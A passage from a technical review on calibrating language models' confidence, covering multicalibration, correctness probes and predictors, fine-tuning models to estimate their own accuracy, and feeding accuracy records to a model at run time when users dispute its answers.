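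(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

The process stops once the predictors agree to within ε on all but a share α of cases. In the example, the first predictor gives 0.7 to rare medical facts and common facts in other subjects, while the second gives 0.5. The measured rate for these questions is 50%, so the first predictor is wrong about them. One more patch, to 0.9 on the remaining questions, makes the two predictors identical. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the predictors are.

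Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, argue that the reference class problem is equivalent to the problem of equally accurate models that disagree, and that this procedure solves it. That goes too far, because Roth and colleagues themselves say they guarantee that the models will agree, not that they will be right. For example, if it rains on half of all days, the data can't reveal whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or whether the rainy days were fixed in advance.

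A more practical limitation is that the procedure makes corrections only where two predictors disagree. If both give 0.8 to every capital and every citation, it changes nothing, even though one group is 30 points more accurate than the other. Someone has to propose a predictor that gives the two groups different values. The theorem therefore replaces the question of which class is right with the more manageable question of whether anyone can find a large class on which the current predictor fails.

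Roth and colleagues build on this with what they call a contestable model. Anyone can name a group, and if the group is large enough and the model's predictions for it are far enough off, those predictions change. A hospital that doubted a developer's figures for children's doses could challenge them this way if the test data contained enough questions about those doses. Good predictors may still disagree on a few cases, and Roth and colleagues suggest spending more effort on these, for instance by sending them to a panel of experts. When a user disputes an answer in one of these cases, the model should check it.

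### What this gives a policy for holding firm

Suppose a developer wants a model to keep a disputed answer if its confidence is at least 0.8, and to check it otherwise. With the original scores, the model would treat every citation the same way as every capital. After the correction, a score of 0.8 corresponds to about the same accuracy in each well-measured group, so one threshold can work for all of them. The corrected score already includes the accuracy record, so a system that lowered it again because citations are often wrong would count that record twice.

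Like a plain accuracy record, multicalibrated scores may not separate right answers from wrong ones within a group. If every citation had a score of 0.65, the model would check all of them, including the 65 out of every 100 that are real. Users also presumably dispute wrong answers more often than right ones, so disputed answers differ from the test answers. A developer with enough reliably marked disputed answers could treat them as a separate group.

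Some changes in what people ask can also undermine the correction, but a change in the mix of subjects doesn't if the model's accuracy on each subject stays the same. Suppose users start asking nine citation questions for every question about a capital. The model now gets 68% right overall. Ordinary calibration depends on the original mix, so its score of 0.8 for every answer is 12 points too high. The corrected scores of 0.95 for capitals and 0.65 for citations are still right.

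But if users start asking for more obscure citations, the model's accuracy within the group drops and 0.65 becomes too high as well. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only for prompts distributed like those in the calibration data, not for prompts designed to make the model fail.

Fedorova and colleagues tested a drastic version of such a change by fitting corrections on one dataset and applying them to another. In three of the twelve combinations, correcting by topic gave a worse Brier score than no correction at all. The topic corrections learned on PopQA, where the model was right 21% of the time, raised the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.432. Corrections based on reasoning alone transferred much better, improving the original scores in eleven combinations. The exception was again PopQA to MMLU, where the Brier score rose only to 0.240. Hesitation in the model's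 reasoning seems to be a warning sign in most subjects, but topics learned from one dataset may not even describe the questions in another.

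## Predicting correctness from outside the model

A *correctness predictor* estimates whether a model's answer is right. It can be a separate model or a *probe*, which is a small classifier on the answering model's internal activations. It is trained on the same kind of graded answers used to build an accuracy record, but it uses details that are lost when the record averages them. It also doesn't need a list of topics, which a developer must write before correcting confidence by topic and which may not suit the next set of questions.

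An accuracy record is the simplest predictor of this kind. It uses only the question's domain, and its prediction for every question in that domain is the share the model got right. For the student's model, the record gives 0.5 for a question about a famous court case and for one about an obscure case. A predictor that also uses the question's wording might give 0.8 for the famous case and 0.2 for the obscure one.

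Predicting a domain's rate *r* for every answer gives a Brier score of *r*(1 − *r*) by the earlier formula, which is 0.09 for the student's chemistry and 0.25 for the legal citations. A perfect predictor would score 0 on both, so the score can improve nearly three times as much in law as in chemistry.

### Building the two kinds

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, train a separate model as follows:

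1. Put thousands of questions with known answers to the answering model, and log its replies.
2. Have a judge model compare each reply with the known answer and mark it right or wrong.
3. Show the predictor the question, the reply and the name of the model that wrote it. Ask whether the reply is correct, and train the predictor to give the recorded verdict, "yes" or "no".
4. For a new reply, take the probability that the predictor assigns to "yes".

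The usual predictor was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, trained on about 10,000 graded replies for each answering model. It outputs a probability and needs only text, so it works without access to the answering model's weights. Training it on 16 replies at a time instead of one reduced its expected calibration error from 14.6 points to 2.5.

A probe does require access to the model's internals. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, build one that reads only the question:

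1. Run a question through the model, and save the activations (the numbers passing through the network) at one layer when the model reaches the end of the question.
2. Let the model answer, and mark the answer.
3. Average the activations over the questions it got right, and separately over those it got wrong. Call the averages *μ*₁ and *μ*₀, and their difference *w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀.
4. Score a new question with activations *h* as (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖, where *μ* is the midpoint of the two averages.

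A higher score means the activations look more like those for questions the model got right. To convert the score into a probability that the answer is correct, a developer must still fit a curve from score to accuracy. The probe needs little training data. It worked well with 160 graded questions, and did as well with 2,560 as with 48,540.

### Whether a model is the best judge of itself

If models had private knowledge of their own accuracy, each should predict itself better than another model can. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own results on MMLU and each other's. The table gives the AUROC:

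| Predictor | Model predicted | Seeing the question only | Seeing the reply too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models' correctness. Xiao and colleagues attribute its advantage when replies were visible to its ability to answer more of the questions correctly itself. Their main comparison uses accuracy instead. Given only the question, Llama correctly predicted whether its own answer would be right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen did so for Llama's answers 78.2% of the time. Those figures are weak evidence because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting that Llama would be right would have been about as accurate.

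Training might have hidden some self-knowledge, so the researchers also had five smaller models judge their own and one another's replies without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. It judged its own replies least well, with an AUROC of 0.794, compared with 0.819 to 0.844 for the other models' replies.

If different models find the same questions difficult, that could hide private knowledge here, as it could in Blandfort and Pawar's test. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two models were typically both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's activations could be used to predict another's correctness. On the questions where only one of the two was right, a model's own activations predicted its correctness about 5% better than the other model's did. They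 had no such advantage in mathematics.

Models seem to have a little private information about which facts they remember, and the student's model needs this information for its citations. But the researchers found it in the activations, and a model may be unable to report it when asked.

### Learning from several models' records

Because a model's self-knowledge helped so little in predicting whether its replies were correct, Xiao and colleagues trained one general predictor on the graded replies of eight models. They compared it with eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's replies. Averaged over the eight models, the general predictor had a higher AUROC than the separate ones, at 0.866 versus 0.825 on MMLU and 0.901 versus 0.869 on TriviaQA. Its accuracy was also about 2 percentage points higher on each benchmark. Its calibration error was similar to theirs, at about 2.4 percentage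 points on MMLU and 2.3 on TriviaQA.

The predictor also worked on models not included in its training. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model's own replies. For Qwen3-32B, the two scores were nearly equal.

Here are the results for one of the eight models, Gemma3-27B, on MMLU:

| Predictor | Verdicts correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
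| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 80.7% | 0.166 | 0.725 |
| Qwen3-32B, shown similar past cases | 83.3% | 0.119 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Gemma's replies | 79.6% | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' replies | 83.6% | 0.029 | 0.865 |

Gemma answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, so that is the baseline for the first column. The specialist predictor barely beat that baseline, though its AUROC shows that it had learned to rank the replies fairly well.

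The method in the second row needs no training. Software searched the log for the five past cases most similar to the new one and put them in the predictor's prompt, each with its verdict. This helped Qwen3-32B but not Qwen3-8B, and it took about 2.6 seconds per reply, compared with an eighth of a second for the trained predictor. It suits a developer who can't train a predictor but can call a strong model. A newly graded answer can also go into the log immediately, whereas a trained predictor has to be trained on it first.

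Xiao and colleagues then removed parts of the input to see what the general predictor relied on. For Llama3.1-8B's answers, the predictor's AUROC was 0.781 when given only the question, 0.852 when also given the chosen option, and 0.890 when given the full reply. So the wording of a reply helps predict correctness beyond what the answer itself provides. When they trained the question-and-option version without the answering model's name, its AUROC fell only to 0.847, and the share of correct verdicts dropped from 78.9% to 76.3%.

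The general predictor had therefore learned mostly to recognize hard questions and wrong answers, and only a little about each model. That works because models are mostly weak in the same subjects. If a new model had an unusual weakness, a predictor trained on other models could easily miss it, but the new model's own accuracy record would show it.

### Reading the question before there is an answer

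Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with two alternatives. One was an "assessor", which predicts a model's success from another company's numerical summary of the question's text and needs no access to the model's internals. The other was the model's own stated confidence. They trained the probe and the assessor on TriviaQA, then tested them on other questions. The averages below are over six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

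| Tested on | Probe (AUROC) | Assessor (AUROC) | Stated confidence (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor was slightly better than the probe on the trivia it was trained on but got much worse on other questions. The probe still worked on other facts and even on sums such as 5 plus 2. Some models answered "I don't know" without being told they could, and the questions they answered this way had the lowest probe scores, so the probe seems to detect something like the model's confidence.

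The probe trained on trivia questions failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. Training it on more trivia questions didn't help. Probes trained on GSM8K itself ranked its questions reasonably well, so the activations do contain a signal about these problems, but it differs from the one that trivia questions reveal. The models answered only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems correctly. Current models do far better, and they usually work through such a problem before answering. A probe that uses activations only up to the end of the question can't use any of that work.

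### One answer, or the question as a whole

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that a confidence score can estimate. *Response calibration* compares the score with whether one particular answer is right, while *capability calibration* compares it with the model's expected success rate over many attempts at the question.

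Suppose the student's model names a real case in 60% of its attempts at one question. A score of 0.6 is then perfect as an estimate of capability. As an estimate for single answers, it still has the average squared error of 0.24 worked out earlier for 60% reliability. In general, if *μ* is the success rate on a question,

capability error = average response error − *μ*(1 − *μ*).

The term *μ*(1 − *μ*) is the variation between attempts, which no score based only on the question can remove.

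An accuracy record averages a model's success rates on the questions in a domain, while a question-only predictor estimates a separate rate for each question. These estimates help a developer decide which questions need a search before the model answers. But when a user disputes a particular answer, the predictor can't distinguish it from other answers to the same question. If one attempt produces a real case and another produces an invented one, both get the same score. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows formally that among answers to the same question, such a predictor always has an AUROC of 0.5, however high its overall AUROC.

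Even scores that use the model's answer may mostly measure how hard the question is. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one measure of a model's certainty had an overall AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 for answers to the same question. In about 99% of the pairs of right and wrong answers used to calculate the overall AUROC, the two answers were to different questions.

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, trained a small network to predict whether a model's answer is correct from the model's activations and its attention between words, across the whole prompt and reply. For Qwen3-1.7B, the network's AUROC was 0.95 on competition mathematics and 0.87 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.86 and 0.71 for a probe that read only the final answer token. Generating the data and training the network for the largest model tested cost about $25. A network trained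 on Qwen3-1.7B also worked on larger Qwen3 models, but Ghasemabadi and Niu warn that it won't judge unrelated models reliably.

These figures still pool different questions, so they don't show how well the network separates two answers to the same question. It is also uncertain whether reading a model's internals is worth the effort once the answer is visible. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of the answer's text, which anyone can compute without the model's weights, match or beat probes in the usual setting.

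*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) found that probes trained on correctness often gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model endorsed than to right answers that it rejected. This is the most worrying result for disputed answers, because such a probe would support the model most strongly when it was sure of a mistake, which is when the user's objection matters most.

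### Probes outside their training domain

Yang and colleagues trained question-only probes to predict a model's success rate on each question, which they measured by sampling 100 answers. They then tested each probe on other datasets. The table gives capability Brier scores for Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, where lower is better. The "plain rate" column gives the approximate score, calculated from the published figures, for always predicting the model's average success rate on that dataset.

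| Tested on | Average success | Plain rate | Probe trained on that dataset | Probe trained on TriviaQA | Probe trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 49% | 0.19 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.292 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 2% | under 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.604 |
| GSM8K | 93% | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.138 | 0.036 |
| MATH-500 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.037 | 0.155 | 0.050 |
| MMLU | 70% | 0.13 | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.114 |

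On its own dataset, the probe clearly beat the plain accuracy rate for trivia, where the model got some answers right and others wrong. On GSM8K there was little left to predict, because the model was almost always right.

The transferred probes did much worse. The GSM8K probe, trained on a dataset where the model usually succeeded, gave high scores to hard factual questions that the model nearly always got wrong. The TriviaQA probe did worse than the plain rate on SimpleQA, even though both datasets consist of factual questions. On MMLU, however, both transferred probes did slightly better than the plain rate.

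The two studies measure different things, which may explain why this result looks worse than the one in *No Answer Needed*. A probe that ranks questions about cities well but is far too confident about all of them gets a good AUROC and a bad Brier score. Both studies found that probes trained on trivia did not reliably predict correctness on mathematics questions.

Training the probe on TriviaQA and GSM8K together gave good results on both but didn't consistently help on MMLU. When the larger gpt-oss-20b reasoned before estimating its chance of success, its stated confidence matched or beat the probe on all seven datasets after being corrected with graded answers. This method requires generating extra text, while the probe adds almost no computation.

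### When the plain table is safer

A probe can rank answers within a domain, which a table of domain rates can't, but it can also rank them in reverse. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval, so they tended to score wrong answers above right ones. Retraining on HaluEval raised the AUROC to 0.99, which shows that the model's activations contained the information but the original probes used the wrong direction to read it.

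Xiao and colleagues' predictor, which reads text, failed less severely. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did (0.896 against 0.895), but its calibration error was 10.5 points. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, cut the error to 3.1 points. A developer can therefore sometimes use an existing predictor to rank answers and fresh results from the domain to set the overall level of its estimates, similar to the group-by-group corrections already described.

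The plain table is the better default when the developer has a reliable rate for a domain but the predictor wasn't trained on similar questions. It also suffices when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, since a predictor can then improve the Brier score very little. Both go out of date when the model changes, but the table needs only a new test, while a probe also needs new activations and retraining. The table is also easier to check. Someone can verify a figure of 500 right out of 1,000 by reviewing the thousand answers, but there is no such set of answers for verifying a predictor's estimate of 0.62 for one citation.

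A developer can choose between the predictor and the plain rate separately for each domain by comparing their Brier scores on graded answers set aside for the test. If the predictor scored 0.18 on citations, where the plain rate scores 0.25, it would be worth using. If it scored 0.10 in chemistry, where the plain rate scores 0.09, the student's model should use the rate from the table. Before using the predictor to decide whether to defend a disputed citation, the developer should also check that it can tell a real case from an invented one when both are answers to the same question.

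## Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Instead of building a separate predictor, a developer can use graded answers to train the answering model to estimate its own accuracy. Most of this work follows a recipe that Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*:

1. Ask the model each question 30 times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
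2. Grade the answers. If 20 of the 30 are right, the model's accuracy on that question is about 0.67.
3. Add a small extra output to the network that produces a single number, and train the model until that number matches the measured accuracy. The model sees only the question.
4. Test the trained model on new questions.

One version of a 52-billion-parameter model was trained on trivia alone, and another on the first four tasks in the table below. Neither was trained on the word problems.

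| Tested on | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked questions by its chance of answering them correctly, and did so even better on arithmetic than on trivia. Its Brier score was still worse on arithmetic because its confidence was at the wrong level. On story completion, it gave almost every question a low chance of being answered correctly, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5.

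In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) used something very close to an accuracy record as the training target. They sorted arithmetic questions by operation and number of digits, measured GPT-3's accuracy on 100 questions of each type, and trained it to state that percentage after every answer of that type. This gives some questions the wrong label. GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, so even "10 × 10 = 100" could be labeled with low confidence.

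"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" describes training GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers, mainly on addition and subtraction. On test questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, its Brier score was 0.22, better than the 0.34 from always giving one confidence level chosen on the training questions. On multiplication and division, it did no better than that constant (0.155 against 0.153).

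### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models learn from this kind of training in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*. They trained ten small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, medical questions from MedMCQA, and arithmetic problems that the researchers generated. The models had to estimate their accuracy before answering, and to answer without written reasoning.

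The researchers held out whole topics for testing. For example, they trained models on 18 medical topics, including surgery and pharmacology, and tested them on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. In arithmetic, they trained on eight combinations of operation and size and tested on multiplication by a single digit.

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on the held-out topics, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of training, because the 0.04 comes from percentages the models wrote and the 0.73 from a numerical output added to the network. The untrained models' answer probabilities might have predicted accuracy much better than the percentages they wrote.

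Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with two properties of a model's answers. *Accuracy* is the probability that the model assigns to the right option. *Consistency* is how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and *M* is the number of options. With four options, the two can differ widely:

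| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on every option | 0.25 | 0 |

On the held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model gave high confidence to many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its actual accuracy on many questions was lower. On the held-out arithmetic, the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency.

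The other models mostly behaved the same way. Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. Single-digit multiplication closely resembles the other arithmetic, while ophthalmology is a separate body of facts. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across individual test questions, confidence followed accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as the distance from the nearest training questions grew.

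The order of learning fits this explanation. Models learned to follow consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this didn't carry over to the held-out topics. The evidence that nearby questions are different relies heavily on arithmetic, which is unusually uniform. It also depends on where in the network the confidence is read, because when the researchers read it from the middle layers instead of the end, it still followed consistency but lost most of its advantage in following accuracy on arithmetic.

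### The same wrong answer every time

Confidence that tracks how consistently a model answers is still useful, because models are usually more consistent when they are right. But it fails when a model repeats the same mistake, which is the kind of mistake a user most needs to be able to correct. Suppose the student's model cites the same nonexistent case every time it gets a certain question. Its confidence will be high, and asking again will only produce the same case. If the student says the citation is wrong, a model that relies on this confidence will defend it.

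The model can't easily detect such errors from its internal signal alone. As Yax and colleagues point out, training data contain falsehoods, and a firmly learned falsehood can produce the same signal as a fact. Telling them apart requires an outside check of the answers.

A developer can partly check whether a model's consistent answers deserve trust by measuring their accuracy separately in each subject. Suppose a model is asked 100 citation questions several times each. It repeats the correct case on 50, repeats the same wrong case on 20, and gives varying wrong answers on the other 30. Only 50 of its 70 consistent answers are right, or 71%. If 90 of its 95 consistent answers in chemistry are right, a consistent answer there justifies 95% confidence. These measurements still won't show which 20 citations are the repeated mistakes.

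### Training on consistency and correctness together

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used a similar correction in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4.1-mini each training question ten times and counted how often it gave its most common answer. They then looked up how often the model was right at that level of agreement in the same dataset. In MMLU-Pro, for instance, the model might be right only 35% of the time when eight of its ten answers agreed. They trained the model to state this accuracy along with its answer.

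The table gives the AUROC and calibration error of the stated confidence for one model trained on the first three datasets together:

| Tested on | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
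| MetaMedQA, medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench, law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

AUROC rose by an average of 0.17 on the training datasets and 0.05 on the new ones. However, the calibration errors before training are misleadingly large on the training datasets. To get a more even spread of consistency, the researchers left out many questions that the model had answered identically all ten times, and it was less accurate on those that remained. They used all of TruthfulQA and MetaMedQA, so the calibration improvements in the two halves of the table aren't comparable. Training on such difficult questions might also have made the model underconfident on ordinary ones, which could explain why its calibration on TruthfulQA got worse.

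The "within domain" test in Steyvers and colleagues' study is also easier than the one in Yax and colleagues' study, because Steyvers and colleagues held out questions from the same datasets rather than whole topics.

In a further experiment, the model was trained to state its raw consistency, without converting it into measured accuracy. AUROC barely changed, but the calibration error on the three training datasets was 0.23 to 0.40 instead of 0.04 to 0.08. Consistency was therefore enough to rank the answers, and the graded answers mainly set the level of the model's confidence.

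Training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence also didn't help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training it to choose didn't improve its stated confidence. Training on both tasks raised AUROC on the new datasets to between 0.66 and 0.79, but the calibration error on TruthfulQA, at 0.13, was still higher than before training.

### Training a model to say whether it knows

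In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models only to separate what they know from what they don't. They asked the model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. The model earned one point for a right answer and one point if its "yes" or "no" matched whether its answer was right. To train the model, they made many copies with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the original model's weights toward the changes that scored best.

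The main measure, *d*′, compares how often a model says "yes" on questions it gets right and on questions it gets wrong, in units of standard deviation. It is 0 if the two rates are equal, and about 1.05 if they are 70% and 30%. Training raised *d*′ for the small model Qwen2.5-3B from 0.29 to 1.02, and its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.75. Its *d*′ after training was slightly above those of GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), which did not have this training.

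This improvement carried over to three other question sets and to invented facts. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about fictional events, then trained it on ordinary trivia to say whether it knew an answer. Its *d*′ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practiced saying whether it knew them. This gain is harder to explain as the model remembering which trivia topics it was good at.

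The level of confidence carried over less well. On NQ Open, a harder set of factual questions, the trained Qwen2.5-3B got only 23% right. Its "yes" or "no" predictions of whether it could answer correctly were right 62% of the time, while predicting "no" for every question would have been right 77% of the time. The published figures imply that it predicted "yes" for about 40% of the questions it got wrong.

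Park and colleagues also tried a standard calibration-training method on the same model. It cut the calibration error on trivia from 73 points to 2 but raised AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64. A developer who wants both good ranking and good calibration has to test for each separately.

### Meta-calibration or local memory?

A model with meta-calibration would recognize, in a subject it hadn't trained on, that its confidence was too high or too low. None of these experiments shows that ability. The models learned a fairly general way to rank their answers, probably based largely on consistency, but what they learned about how often they were right was more specific to the subjects they trained on. Training on 18 medical topics didn't prevent Qwen3.5-9B from being confidently wrong on the other three, so a hospital couldn't assume that training on general medicine had taught a model its accuracy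 on children's doses.

That conclusion is provisional because the models were mostly small, and the studies scored confidence on individual questions without asking the trained models how accurate they were in a whole subject. Broader training might also leave fewer subjects far from the training data. Kadavath and colleagues got better results on word problems when they trained on four tasks instead of one, even though none of the four was word problems.

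A model could also keep training as it meets new subjects. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects a change in the kind of question and then updates the model over the next 50 questions. The system needs no graded answers because it adjusts the model's stated confidence toward the model's own judgment of whether its answer is true. This cut calibration error by 56% to 78% in four small models. But if a model judges a wrong answer to be true, the system has no graded answer to correct that judgment.

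### What training offers over a table

A trained model needs no table lookup, so nobody has to decide which row applies to a question. For the parent's question about a child's dose, a table gives five conflicting figures, while the model can give one estimate that draws on everything it learned about medicine, arithmetic and rare facts. The estimate can also change with the conversation. In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, the model's predicted chance of answering correctly rose when the prompt included a relevant source, though they had trained it only on questions alone.

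Preparing the training data can take a lot of work. Steyvers and colleagues needed ten answers to each of 4,800 questions, and a developer has to repeat the process for each new version of the model. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for methods that need no training, because training adds work and may not generalize to other models and tasks.

The training can also change the answers whose accuracy the model is supposed to predict. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, fine-tuning on a record of behavior changed the behavior. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy stayed about the same after Steyvers and colleagues' training, but Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on trivia rose from 36% to 51% in Park and colleagues' experiment. Such a gain is welcome, but it makes the old record of the model's accuracy wrong, as would later training aimed at one weak domain. Yax and colleagues avoided the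 problem by putting the new skill in a removable set of weights, but their models couldn't answer questions while those weights were active. A developer would have to switch the weights on to estimate confidence and off to answer questions.

Mistakes are harder to find and fix in a trained model than in a table. If a hospital shows that the figure for children's doses should be 60% instead of 80%, a developer can change one row of the table. A trained model doesn't store the 80% in any one place that the developer can inspect, so correcting it takes more training, followed by new tests in other subjects to check that their estimates haven't changed.

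## Giving the record to the model while it is in use

A developer can correct one row of a table in seconds, but the table has no effect on a dispute until some part of the system reads it. *Run-time lookup* means fetching the relevant accuracy record during a conversation and passing it to whatever decides how to respond. For the parent who disputes a child's dose, the steps could be:

1. Classify the question. Software assigns it to children's doses of rarely prescribed drugs, using the question alone, so that the wording of a later objection can't change the class.
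2. Fetch the row. It gives the share right (six out of ten), the model version that the developer tested and the date of the test. If a newer version is now running, the row is weaker evidence.
3. Correct the figure. Ten questions are very few, so the software pulls the 60% toward the 80% for medicine and gets about 73%.
4. Pass on that one number, with the size of the sample behind it.
5. Decide. At 73%, with a child's safety at stake, the model should look up the dose before defending it.

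The third step should also allow for mistakes in marking. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions, and an automatic marker scored them at 86% and 88%. Their scores rose to 91% and 92% after an audit found right answers that had been marked wrong and dropped one question whose answer is disputed (where French fries come from).

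The fourth step gives the model a single number because models repeat a figure much more accurately than they estimate one. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer multiple-choice questions from 20 MMLU subjects, in sessions of 50, while a simulated user commented on the answers. When the prompt included a model's measured accuracy in each subject, all 18 models repeated it exactly. Three models also had to estimate their accuracy from 398 accurately marked answers. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 1 point, and the small Qwen2.5-7B by 16.5. When the 18 models had only the user's comments to go on, their average errors ranged from 16 to 59 points.

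The comments caused problems largely because they often contained no clear verdict. When the researchers counted the verdicts, the average error was 15 points. Correcting every wrong verdict reduced it only to 11, and the remaining error came from answers without a usable verdict. Yin and colleagues didn't test whether knowing the right figure changes what a model does. The simulated users sometimes disputed an answer, but the models never had to reply.

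### Three places for the figure

The simplest place to put the record is the *system prompt*, the text a developer gives the model before the user's first message. The developer writes it before anyone knows the question, so it must contain the whole table unless software adds the right row later. The model must also use the percentage to decide how firmly to hold its answer, and a line in the prompt may not be enough to make it do so. Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, then had a user dispute its answers. The model abandoned 7.3% of its right answers, compared with 7.9% without the instruction, and corrected about as many wrong ones. Its replies were limited to 96 tokens. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that telling models to match their stated confidence to their internal probabilities made no significant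 difference. An accuracy figure contains more information than either instruction, so it may work better.

Alternatively, the model could call a *tool*, a function that takes the name of a class and returns its row. Only the relevant row enters the conversation, and the developer can check a log to see what the model read. But an overconfident model may not call the tool when it most needs to, or it may give it the wrong class. If the model classed the parent's question as arithmetic, the tool would return an accuracy of 97%. A developer can avoid both problems by having software call the tool whenever a user disputes an answer.

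A separate controller can instead read the record and give the answering model an instruction, such as to keep the answer and explain it, or to search before replying. The answering model then never has to interpret a percentage. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a similar controller, in which a judge audits a model's reasoning and has the model try again until an attempt passes or the retries run out, though that judge doesn't use an accuracy record.

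A controller that used the model's accuracy in each domain could apply Lee's break-even rule, letting the model reconsider where its accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*) and telling it to keep its answer elsewhere. Here *c* is the rate at which the model corrects wrong answers when it reconsiders, and *k* is the rate at which it abandons right ones. The controller would also need both rates for each domain, because the break-even point varies. For Qwen3-4B, it was 76% on MMLU but 93% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

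Lee also tested something close to a controller under real pushback. When a predictor judged the model's first answer right, software altered the model's activations to make it keep that answer. In some versions, the software did the opposite when the predictor judged the answer wrong. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B, while a perfect predictor would have raised it by 6.9 and 1.5. A table with one rate per subject would probably rank answers less well than the actual predictors, which had an AUROC of 0.81. The test did not let the models reason before responding, so a controller that makes the model check its answer could achieve more than one that only makes the model keep it.

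### Replaying a game of confidence

Several experiments have given models facts about their own performance and shown how the models use them when no user is objecting.

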